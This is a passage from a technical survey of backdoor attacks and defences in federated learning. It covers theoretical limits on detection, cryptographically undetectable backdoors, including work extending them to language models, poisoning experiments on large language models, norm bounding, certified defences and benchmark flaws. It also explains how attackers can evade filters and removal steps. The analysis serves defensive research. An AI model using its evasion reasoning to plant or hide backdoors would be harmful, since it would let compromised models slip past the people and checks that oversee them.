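Suppose the server's statistic follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for honest updates and on 0.5 for malicious ones. The distance between the two curves is $2\Phi(0.25)-1 \approx 0.20$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The best cut-off is 0.25, halfway between the centres. It catches 60 per cent of malicious updates and rejects 40 per cent of honest ones. If the server could reject only 5 per cent of honest updates, it would catch 13 per cent of malicious ones.

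*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same limit as an error rate. If malicious and clean cases are equally common, any test is wrong at least $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$ of the time, which is 40 per cent in this example. A test that compares how likely the evidence is under each distribution achieves this minimum, but using it requires knowing both distributions.

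### Linking a client's updates over time

The limit changes if the server can collect many updates from the same client. The average of 100 independent updates has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a shift of 0.5 is five standard deviations. The distance rises to $2\Phi(2.5)-1 \approx 0.99$. With a cut-off of 0.25 for the average, the server catches 99.4 per cent of malicious clients and wrongly flags 0.6 per cent of honest ones.

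This helps only if the server knows which updates came from the same client and each client takes part often enough. Ten hospitals that join every round would each supply 100 updates in 100 rounds. But if a billion phones are eligible and 5,000 join each round, the server would collect only 50 million updates in 10,000 rounds, or one for every 20 phones. An attacker with many fake clients can also choose to use each one only once.

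Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that it provably prevents anyone from detecting anomalies in what participants submit. A malicious update can still leave a faint trace in the total. If the server sees only the sum of ten values in the example, one of them malicious, the shift is 0.16 standard deviations and the distance is 0.06. Even if the server noticed the shift, it could not tell which client was responsible.

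Linking also helps less when honest clients differ from one another in lasting ways. Suppose persistent differences between clients account for half of the variance among honest updates, and malicious clients vary in the same way around their own centre. Averaging 100 updates from each client removes only the random half of the variance, so the distance rises only from 0.20 to about 0.28, and further rounds hardly increase it.

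### When the server does not know the attack

A real update has many parameters, and a server could in principle combine small shifts in all of them. Suppose an update has 10,000 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a backdoor shifts every entry by 0.05, some up and some down. If the server knows the pattern of ups and downs, it can combine the shifts into one of five standard deviations, which again gives a distance of 0.99. If every direction is equally likely, the best it can do is measure the update's length. The backdoor adds about 25 to a squared length of about 10,000, which has a standard deviation of about 141 across honest clients, so the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by only about 0.07.

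The same backdoor is therefore nearly undetectable unless the server knows what to look for, in which case it is easy to detect. Pichler and colleagues prove a much more general result for training data. Their detector is given the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, but not the distribution of the poison. It has to work for every clean distribution and every poison distribution at least $1-\beta$ away from it in total variation. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every such detector does no better than random guessing on some pair of clean and poison distributions.

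Poisoned data can be hard to detect even when its distribution is very far from that of clean data. Suppose all possible examples are equally common in clean data, and the poison is drawn from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.999, where the maximum is 1. But every poisoned example could also appear in clean data, so a detector without access to the secret set can only check whether examples repeat more often than they should. When there are many possible examples, this requires an enormous dataset.

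Pichler and colleagues calculate how large a training set would have to be to detect backdoors with an error rate of 10 per cent when $\beta=0.001$. It would need at least $10^{3697}$ images for CIFAR-10, at least $10^{116}$ for black-and-white pictures of digits, and at least about ten entries for a small table of iris flower measurements. They also prove that detection is always possible when the number of possible examples is small enough. By their formula, if only ten different examples exist and a tenth of the data is poisoned, about 26,500 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate of 10 per cent.

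The result carries over to federated learning when a malicious client trains as instructed on poisoned data. The client's update is computed from the data, so it cannot be easier to classify than the data. But the figures for images count every possible arrangement of pixels. Almost all of these look like noise, while real photographs are far more regular. The theorem also treats any sufficiently different distribution as a backdoor, whether or not it makes the model misbehave. In the simple case above, the poison could be correctly labelled and harmless.

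Pichler and colleagues describe one case in which the poison is effective. Their detector projects two-dimensional data onto a fixed line and checks whether the result has the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line flips labels and shifts points so that the projection keeps its distribution. Poisoning half of the 150 examples changed the classifier's decision boundary, and the detector did not flag the poisoning.

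They conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues reached the same conclusion by arguing that triggers are features. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector for a particular federation whose operator knows what honest clients' data look like.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues introduced edge-case backdoors and proved three results about them in the same paper. The first is that, under certain conditions, if a model has adversarial examples, a limited change to its weights can give it a backdoor. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that an unaltered model gets them wrong.

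The proof alters a single layer, $l$. Its new weights $W_l'$ must produce the same output as before on every ordinary example. On every edge-case example, they must produce the output that the old weights gave for the adversarial version. The later layers then do the rest, because they already turn that output into the wrong answer. These requirements form a system of linear equations, and the smallest solution satisfies

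$$\lVert W_l - W_l' \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change needed to make an adversarial example, $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of edge-case examples, and $\rho_l$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's activations for all examples. A small $\rho_l$ means that some combination of examples is almost redundant, so the required change may be large. For the 784 training pictures of Southwest planes that Wang and colleagues used, the bound is $28\varepsilon/\rho_l$.

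The equations are certain to have a solution only if the activation matrix has full row rank, meaning that no example's activations are a linear combination of the others'. This requires at least as many activations as examples, including the ordinary ones. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and the 784 images of planes, the layer would need at least 50,784 inputs, but the last layer of the network in the CIFAR-10 experiments has 512. The theorem also covers only fully connected networks whose layers have a norm of at most 1, and that network was mostly convolutional. An attacker could apply the construction to fewer examples, but would then have no guarantee for the rest.

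Wang and colleagues infer that defending against backdoors cannot be easier than defending against adversarial examples. This is reasonable if defending means building a model that no small change of weights could backdoor. A server that judges updates has an easier task, since it can leave the model vulnerable and reject the update that exploits the weakness. The theorem bounds how long the malicious change has to be, but not how much its direction differs from that of honest updates. Because the server averages updates, a lone attacker among ten clients has to send a change ten times as long as the one the theorem describes if the other clients' updates cancel out or are small.

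If an edge-case example produces almost the same activations as an ordinary one, the construction in the proof needs a large change to the model to separate them. This helps defenders somewhat and gives attackers one reason to prefer rare inputs.

### NP-hardness and a corrected proof

Wang and colleagues' second result is that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard. They define detection as deciding whether a network $f$ differs from a reference function $g$ on any input whose values all lie between 0 and 1. The proof starts from 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false can satisfy every condition in a list, with conditions such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". They show how to turn any such list into a network $f$ that outputs zero everywhere unless the conditions can all be satisfied, and they let $g$ be zero everywhere. A fast algorithm for deciding whether $f$ and $g$ differ would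 therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

This worst-case result rules out a fast method that is right about every network, but a fast method could still be right about nearly all networks that arise from training. The definition of a backdoor is also stricter than a server needs, because it counts a single differing input as a backdoor, even if that input is meaningless noise. In practice, the server has no perfect reference $g$ to compare with. A detector that rejects unusual updates solves a different problem, so NP-hardness does not limit how often it can be right.

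The third result is that a backdoor can occupy such a small region that searches using gradients will almost certainly miss it. A gradient shows how the output changes when each input value changes slightly, and many search methods use it to move towards inputs with a higher output. The proof compares two single-unit networks, one that outputs zero for all permitted inputs and one whose output is zero until the average of the $n$ input values exceeds a threshold, then rises with the average. Below the threshold, both networks have zero output and zero gradient, so the gradient gives a search that starts there no direction to move in.

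The published proof has an error. It sets the threshold at one half and states that the region above it has a probability of at most $e^{-n/2}$ when inputs are spread uniformly. By symmetry, the average of uniform values between 0 and 1 exceeds one half exactly half of the time, so a search from a random starting point would land in the region on every second attempt. A threshold of three quarters repairs the argument. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives

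$$\Pr\!\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \ge \frac{3}{4}\right] \le e^{-2n(1/4)^2} = e^{-n/8}$$

The networks still differ by a quarter when all inputs are 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, the bound is below $10^{-166}$.

The corrected result applies to searches that start from random inputs. Neural Cleanse and DifFense search for inputs that reveal a backdoor, but they start from real images, which are nothing like uniform noise. A tester might also try an all-white image. A detector that inspects the weights could easily find the backdoor in this example too, because the suspicious unit computes an average and compares it with 0.75. Larger networks can hide such a unit better, but the proposition doesn't establish how well.

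### Undetectable backdoors

Cryptography gives much stronger results. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

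They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm $A$ can tell a backdoored model $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained model $h$:

$$\Bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[A(h)=1]\Bigr| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

The left side is again the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The right side shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter $n$. Unlike the total variation limit, this one applies only to tests that run in feasible time.

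Their first construction works for any model, but it guarantees only black-box undetectability, so the backdoor is sure to escape only a tester who can query the model but not look inside. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, and changes the output if it is. Without the secret key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature checker.

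The second construction is white-box undetectable, meaning that a tester cannot detect it even with all the weights and the training data. It uses random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of a network consists of random numbers and only the output layer is trained. The attacker follows this method but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction, the key. Adding the key to an input flips the model's answer. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain lattice problems on which much modern cryptography relies. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE therefore cannot detect this backdoor unless they break that cryptography.

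*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) concludes that no statistical defence can detect the backdoor unless the hardness assumption is false. This is true of defences that run in a feasible time, but one with unlimited computing power could in principle detect it.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes this exception for a class of deeper networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input values to $m$, later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs must be whole numbers. The total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors, so even unlimited computing power hardly helps a detector. With hundredfold compression, that is about 0.1 before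 those factors. Unlike the usual kind, this backdoor lets its owner turn any input into a very different one that produces almost the same output, which could make a system treat two unlike things as alike.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the lattice-based construction, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. The backdoor is undetectable, but its key gives the attacker no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples that are at least as strong. For their own construction, Bogdanov and colleagues prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody without the key can efficiently do nearly as well as someone who has it.

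*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues cover only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. An already trained model has no such distribution to imitate. Later work uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works, to extend white-box undetectability to more general networks and language models. Bogdanov and colleagues say that this remains far from practical and that even the honest models in that work have to contain obfuscated programs.

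### Why a federated client is a weaker attacker

In all of these constructions, the attacker trains the whole model or at least chooses its random starting weights. A federated client does neither, because the server or whoever set up the training supplies the starting model and the client can send only a change to it. If the first layer is meant to stay fixed, any change to it shows up as a non-zero entry in the update. If the layer is trainable, the server knows the old values and can compare the change with those of other clients. Averaging then mixes the malicious change with honest ones, and the proofs do not cover backdoors that must survive averaging.

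The noise a client adds for privacy is the closest thing it has to secret randomness. RING exploits that noise, but the evidence for its success is experimental rather than a cryptographic proof. These theorems do not settle whether a client could use its noise to plant a provably undetectable backdoor.

The theorems matter more if the starting model comes from an untrustworthy source. A federation may begin with a downloaded model, which could already contain a backdoor. Comparing client updates would not reveal it, since every client would start from the same compromised model and none would need to behave unusually.

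Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be converted into a slightly larger one that behaves identically and does not change under gradient descent, whatever the training goal. Further training would therefore never remove a backdoor from the converted network. In federated learning, however, converting the whole model would soon be obvious, because honest clients who trained by gradient descent would all send back updates of zero.

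### Backdoors planted through labels

A client that only poisons its data is weaker still. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot achieve cryptographic secrecy if the rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels. To produce a model that recognises new triggers, training has to learn the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule equally well, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker's model.

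Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret key determined which lists were triggers. When the key was a single position in the list, the attackers' models recognised triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy and the defenders' models with 85 to 93 per cent. When the key involved all 16 positions in a complicated way, both sides' models were about 50 per cent accurate, which is chance. The attackers' models scored 82 to 87 per cent on their training data because they had memorised much of it, but they could not apply the rule to new lists.

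The theorem is of limited use to a server because the defender needs correctly labelled examples of inputs with and without the trigger. Before anyone suspects a backdoor, the server has no such examples. It might collect some after an incident, such as several cars misreading the same advertisement. The theorem also concerns reconstructing a known backdoor's rule rather than detecting whether an update contains a backdoor.

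In another experiment, Kaneko obtained examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. The triggers were texts containing all $k$ chosen strings. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search used the exact sentence the backdoor was meant to produce, which a server would not normally know.

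The theorem does not cover an attacker who edits the update directly or designs its inputs around a secret key, and a malicious client can do either. The result therefore rules out one way to build an unbreakable backdoor but does not make the remaining attacks easier to detect.

### Recognising a trigger when it appears

The most encouraging theorems concern a different moment, after the model is in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game in which the defender has to judge a particular input:

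1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

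The trigger must be random because otherwise the attacker could choose both functions to suit it. Either function could then pass for the backdoored version of the other, and the defender could not tell which one was backdoored.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of two labels, and it measures how flexible the class is. The defender wins by taking a small random sample of inputs, labelling them with the function it received, and learning a new function from them. The sample is small enough that it will probably miss the inputs the attacker altered. After repeating this many times, the defender takes a majority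 vote on the suspicious input and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the received function.

Christiano and colleagues also prove that any class that can be learnt efficiently can be defended efficiently. Defence can be much faster than learning, as it is for decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. Singling out the very few inputs that a backdoor affects takes a long series of questions, so the defender can count the questions for each input and treat a high count as suspicious. In a tree with 1,000 end points, at most 0.05 per cent of random inputs need more than 20 questions. But Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible for the class of all reasonably small computer circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, because an attacker can then hide the altered answer inside a scrambled program.

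Christiano and colleagues chose to study inputs because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that looking for a backdoor in the model alone can be hopeless. Their positive results are therefore about inputs and do not help a server decide which updates to reject. They could help whoever runs the finished model, but the guarantee doesn't cover triggers that the attacker picks, such as a racing stripe or an airline, and a federated attacker normally picks the trigger. The condition on $\varepsilon$ is also demanding. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters, and if it were a million, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a million for the guarantee to mean much, so a natural feature that appears in one photograph in 100,000 would be too common.

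Unlike the defender in this game, a federated server has copies of earlier shared models. If one of these was known to predate the attack, the server could run a suspicious input through both that model and the new one and compare their outputs. A difference would be only weak evidence of a backdoor, because honest training also changes outputs, especially on rare inputs that the old model had not yet learnt to classify.

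## Defences that do not rely on detection alone

A server can defend a model without deciding which clients are malicious. It can limit how far each client moves the model, add noise that masks small changes, or retrain the combined model on clean data to remove any backdoor. But the server needs something in advance, such as a suitable limit, an upper bound on the attack's size or a few thousand clean examples.

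### Norm bounding and noise

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, assumed that attackers know the server's length limit and always stay within it. Against such attackers, rejecting long updates has the same effect as shortening them, so the server shortens every update to a length of at most $M$ before averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{u_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert u_i\rVert / M)}$$

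If the server clips each update to norm $M$ and averages the updates from $m$ clients, a single client can move the model by at most $M/m$ in a round, whatever it sends. This bound does not require an honest majority or any assumption about the trigger.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on digits written by 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, one of them malicious. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90 per cent of honest updates had a length below 2. Limiting updates to a length of 3, which lets the attacker move the model by up to 0.1 per round, stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on the main task. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the model weakened the attack further. The paper gives the noise as a variance of 0.025 in the text but as a standard deviation of 0.025 in a caption. The variance in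 the text would make the standard deviation about six times larger. The paper does not explain how to choose the limit or the amount of noise.

Honest clients helped correct the backdoor in this test because they held correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers. Few clients would have the data to correct an edge-case backdoor. A norm limit also restricts only how fast an attacker can move the model. With a limit of 0.1 per round, an attacker who pushed in one direction for 100 rounds could move the model by 10 unless honest updates counteracted the shift.

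In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, norm bounding cut the success rate of a backdoor planted in a single round with enlarged updates from 99.4 per cent to zero. When attackers instead sent ordinary-sized updates in every round they were selected for, norm bounding reduced the success rate only from 58.2 to 48.9 per cent.

A limit on update length that works on one dataset may fail on another. *FTA* (2023), which proposes an attack, tested a limit that is adjusted each round using the average length of the updates, after dropping the longest and shortest. The limit held back earlier attacks on three image datasets but failed on a dataset of handwritten characters. Honest updates on that dataset had a length of about 1.2 in the tenth round, compared with 0.3 on a dataset of small clothing images. When honest updates are longer, the server has to set a higher limit, which also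 lets attackers send longer updates.

*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes a further difficulty with text. A backdoor can change only the numbers that represent a few rare words in a language model. Honest clients seldom use those words, so they seldom overwrite the change, and the change can have a small norm because it affects so few parameters. The tightest norm limit that left ordinary performance intact slowed the backdoor but hardly reduced its final success. Noise strong enough to interfere noticeably with the main task still left attack success at about 75 per cent.

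*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that three backdoors in a model of Reddit comments still worked 60 to 70 per cent of the time under a norm limit. Adding weak noise lowered the success rates of two of them by only about five more percentage points.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that limits and noise strong enough to stop their word-prediction backdoor greatly reduced main-task accuracy. Under milder settings, their attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5 per cent of a round's participants. Sun and colleagues' encouraging result therefore seems to depend on their task, the small number of attackers and honest clients who could correct the error.

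### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no attack up to a stated size could have changed the model's answer on a given input. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first general method for certifying federated models against backdoors. In each round, the server averages the updates, shrinks the model if its length exceeds a limit $\rho_t$, and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter. After training, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote of their answers on each input.

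The noise makes the proof possible. A backdoor shifts the model, and if that shift is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the shifted model are distributed almost like those of a clean one. A class that wins the vote clearly among one set of copies must then also win among the other. The certificate says that the vote on a particular input is the same as it would have been without the attack, provided that the trigger changes each poisoned example by less than a certified radius. For $R$ identical attackers, the radius is

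$$\mathrm{RAD} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,R\,L\,a}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\bigl(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\bigr)}{\prod_t \bigl(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma)-1\bigr)}}$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's. $L$ limits how much a change to an example can alter the training gradient. The quantity $a$ measures one attacker's strength. It equals the attacker's weight in the average multiplied by the factor by which it enlarges its update, the number of local training steps, the learning rate and the poisoned share of each batch. The product in the formula runs over the rounds after the attack.

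In Xie and colleagues' main settings for handwritten digits, one of 20 clients poisons 5 per cent of each batch and enlarges its update tenfold. With equal weights, $a$ is 0.00075, $L$ is about 4.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.01. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, $p_A$ is about 0.94 and $p_B$ about 0.06 after allowing for sampling error, and the radius is just under 2. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a trigger that turns four black pixels white has a magnitude of exactly 2, so it lies just outside the guarantee. The backdoor in the experiments had a magnitude of 0.1, the same as changing each of four pixels by 5 per cent of full brightness.

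The radius shrinks in proportion to the number of attackers and to how much they enlarge their updates. With eight attackers instead of one, it would be about 0.25. CRFL doesn't rely on assumptions about what an attack looks like, but a server can calculate a certificate only by assuming upper limits on the attack's strength, because it doesn't know how many attackers there are, how much they enlarge their updates, or what share of the data they poisoned.

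The proof also requires a convex loss, meaning one whose graph curves upwards everywhere. Neural networks don't meet this condition, so Xie and colleagues tested logistic regression, a simple model with one layer. All attackers must act in the same single round and behave honestly afterwards, though the paper suggests how to extend the analysis to repeated attacks. The value of $L$ used in the experiments assumes that the poisoned example keeps its label, but the attackers in those experiments changed labels, so the published radius doesn't account for that change.

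According to the formula, the radius should grow without bound as honest training continues, because every factor in the product is below 1. It did not grow in the experiments, and Xie and colleagues attribute this to numerical issues. But the limit $\rho_t$ was more than 200 times $\sigma$, so each factor was less than $10^{-8000}$ below 1, and the radius would not grow noticeably over any feasible number of rounds, even with exact arithmetic.

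Certified defences also reduce accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared defences on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attack. Main-task accuracy was 86.6 per cent with plain averaging and with norm bounding, but 64.1 per cent with CRFL and 74.2 per cent with another certified method, which trains many models on different groups of clients and combines their predictions by voting. Fang and Chen found that the CRFL noise needed to stop their attack in most rounds reduced main-task accuracy by nearly half. Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition, so operators who use CRFL on them lose accuracy without getting the certificate.

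### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy can also provide a certificate, because it limits the effect of any single training record, including a poisoned one. Suppose a randomised training method has $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, and gives a certain wrong answer 1 per cent of the time. One poisoned record could raise this to at most 2.7 per cent, three records to 20 per cent, and four records to 55 per cent. A majority vote over many models trained this way would therefore be guaranteed to withstand three poisoned records, but not four.

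*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends this idea to attackers who change both the training data and the model's later input, as an attacker with an artificial trigger does. Its method tracks the whole trade-off between $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ instead of a single pair, which gives tighter guarantees when a defender combines different kinds of randomness. The method can also handle more general training methods than earlier certificates, which covered only simple training or narrow kinds of attack. The experiments used centralised training on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. In federated learning, a malicious client can poison all its records or send an arbitrary update, so the guarantee would have to cover whole clients.

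### Large and small deviations

Fenaux and colleagues argue that bounding, filtering and removal fail in predictable ways, and that a server can use one to cover for another. Their theory, which they call Hammer and Anvil, describes a backdoor attack by a single number, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them malicious, this deviation is

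$$\delta = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} u_i\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{1}{f}\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}} u_i\Bigr] \right\rVert$$

Here $\delta$ is the deviation of a malicious update, and is unrelated to the $\delta$ in differential privacy. Filters and robust aggregation (the anvil) work best when the deviation is large, because a distant update is easy to spot and limiting its influence weakens it more. Removal (the hammer) works best when the deviation is small, because further training on clean data can then undo the change without damaging the rest of the model. Let $\delta_1$ be the deviation above which the server's filter stops every backdoor, and $\delta_2$ the deviation below which removal erases every backdoor. If $\delta_2$ is smaller than $\delta_1$, an attacker can aim for a deviation between them, where neither defence is guaranteed to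 work.

Suppose a filter blocks every update with a deviation above 1.0, and removal erases every backdoor planted with a deviation below 0.6. An attack with a deviation of 0.8 survives both. The server could train longer on clean data until removal works up to 1.0, but it would risk overwriting what the model had learnt from clients. It could also tighten the filter to 0.6, but that would exclude more honest clients with unusual data.

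The theory explains why adding a second filter often helps less than adding a removal step, but it describes an attack by a single distance, which misses important differences between attacks. If two attackers send updates 10 units from the honest average in opposite directions, their average equals the honest one and $\delta$ is zero, although any filter would flag both updates. Two backdoors with the same deviation can also differ in how well they survive further training, for instance because the clean data contain examples that correct only one of them. The limits $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ therefore depend on the attack as well as the defence, and a server can't measure them in advance.

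Fenaux and colleagues defeated median of means, a robust aggregation rule, with two clients out of 20 by making the malicious updates enormous. This contradicts their statement that every filter or robust rule removes any backdoor above some deviation. A rule that never rejects an update still gives an enormous one some influence, and over thousands of parameters and many rounds this can be enough to implant the backdoor.

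### Combining a filter with removal

For the removal step, Fenaux and colleagues trained the combined model for up to 100 passes over 2,000 clean images. They varied the learning rate on a fixed schedule, and they capped the size of each training step because training without the cap often destroyed the model. They paired the removal step with six existing defences and tested each pair on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, against the attacker who sees every honest update. The table shows the smallest number of malicious clients that defeated each pair, with attack success and main-task accuracy in per cent. If no number up to eight defeated a pair, the table gives the rates for eight.

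| Defence combined with removal | Malicious clients needed | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | More than 8 | 13.66 | 74.86 |
| Krum | More than 8 | 26.87 | 76.03 |
| Multi-Metrics | More than 8 | 35.51 | 79.56 |
| Norm bounding | 4 | 67.86 | 83.50 |
| Median of means | 2 | 84.73 | 79.11 |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 94.26 | 81.18 |

Four or fewer malicious clients had been enough to defeat each of the seven defences the group tested on their own, including this removal step, so the first three rows are a large improvement. The three successful pairs all begin with a method that rejects updates, while the three that failed all begin with one that only limits their influence. Outlier detection therefore still helps considerably, even though it fails alone.

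With eight attackers and no defence, main-task accuracy was 84.64 per cent. The successful pairs lowered this by 5 to 10 percentage points, which is more than the "minimal degradation" Fenaux and colleagues describe. They repeated the tests with non-identical data and with handwritten digits, and all three pairs again worked against eight attackers. With non-identical data, attack success was between 12.63 and 37.89 per cent and accuracy was between 70.14 and 74.31 per cent.

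"Survived" here means that the backdoor worked less than half the time. With Multi-Metrics and removal, more than a third of triggered inputs still produced the attacker's output, a rate that would be hard to accept in a road-sign reader, for example. Familiar attacks, which didn't adapt to the defence, mostly succeeded 3 to 4 per cent of the time against the same pairs, so the adaptive attacks still had a real effect.

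The claim that some pair of defences can close the gap completely is a conjecture. Fenaux and colleagues present their results as evidence for it, but such tests cannot rule out a better attack. They reused the attacks they had designed against each pair's first defence, and argued that the best attack on that defence must also be the best on the pair. They therefore assumed that only the size of the deviation matters, but an attacker might do better with a deviation of the same size that implants a more durable backdoor. Their comparison with familiar attacks included Neurotoxin, which aims for durability by changing parameters that honest clients rarely alter, but it did not include an edge-case backdoor. Removal may be weak against such backdoors, since 2,000 ordinary images are unlikely to include the rare ones that would correct the error.

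The main new requirement is the clean images, which make up 4 per cent of the training data, slightly less than the average client holds. Using more brought little improvement. Fenaux and colleagues suggest getting them from a trusted client, a public dataset or volunteers. Dao and colleagues object that defences needing clean data on the server undermine the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. This objection is too strict if volunteers or a public source supply the data, but the images must still resemble what clients hold. A combined defence therefore requires more knowledge of the honest clients' data, though less of the attack.

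### Errors and mismatched tests

All these comparisons rely on published experiments, many of which Dao and colleagues found hard to trust. Experiments vary in how much clients differ from one another and how many attackers there are. Some attackers act in one round, some at fixed intervals and some whenever the server selects them. Most papers ignore whether attackers share a dataset, although this strongly affects how long some backdoors last.

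Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in the code. Most attacks add the trigger after the program has rescaled the image, although a real attacker can alter only the original. 3DFed's code contained a faulty version of DeepSight that was much worse at detecting malicious updates. Neurotoxin's code used the same poisoned data for training and testing. The attack A3FL became much less effective when Dao and colleagues changed the permitted range of pixel values. They say rescaled values must lie between 0 and 1, but another common way of rescaling gives values between about −2 and 2, the range A3FL used, so the original range may not have been an error.

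Some attacks and defences rely on unrealistic assumptions. Some attacks require malicious clients to coordinate their triggers or to train until the backdoor works well, which could make them miss the server's deadline. Some defences assume clean data or change the training procedure.

The benchmark runs attacks and defences under the same conditions, with 10 per cent of clients malicious. The table shows how detectors performed against a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, with ten clients per round, and on FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters divided by writer, with 30 clients per round. "Caught" is the percentage of malicious updates that the detector flagged, and "correct" is the percentage of flagged updates that were malicious. Both cover only rounds with an attacker.

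| Detector | CIFAR-10, caught | CIFAR-10, correct | FEMNIST, caught | FEMNIST, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5 | 4.1 | 69.4 | 13.5 |
| DeepSight | 10.4 | 6.7 | 93.7 | 58.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 83.0 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6 | 10.7 | 42.7 | 29.5 |

Of these four detectors, Multi-Krum caught the largest share of malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and DeepSight the smallest, but the two swapped places on FEMNIST. Multi-Krum was also given the number of malicious updates in each round, which no real server would know. On CIFAR-10, FLAME did worse than flagging clients at random, which would have been correct about 15 per cent of the time, although it had rejected every malicious update in its designers' tests.

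Dao and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that attacks with optimised triggers, A3FL and IBA, defeat all detectors. BackdoorIndicator reduced A3FL's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 96.9 per cent without a defence to 17.2 per cent, though by flagging almost every client. IBA succeeded 100 per cent of the time against every detector, but Multi-Krum caught 81.8 per cent of its updates and BackdoorIndicator 99.3 per cent.

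The detectors often recognised the malicious updates, but the attack still worked. Dao and colleagues report that IBA's triggers succeeded up to 60 per cent of the time before any client had sent a poisoned update. Such a trigger acts largely as an adversarial example, exploiting weaknesses in a model that has not been poisoned, and inspecting updates cannot prevent this. Counting its success as a failure of backdoor detection therefore understates how well the detectors work.

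The benchmark itself may be flawed. One detector, FLDetector, caught exactly 20.0 per cent of malicious updates on CIFAR-10 under all five attacks, which suggests that something other than the attacks determined the result.

### What defence papers leave out

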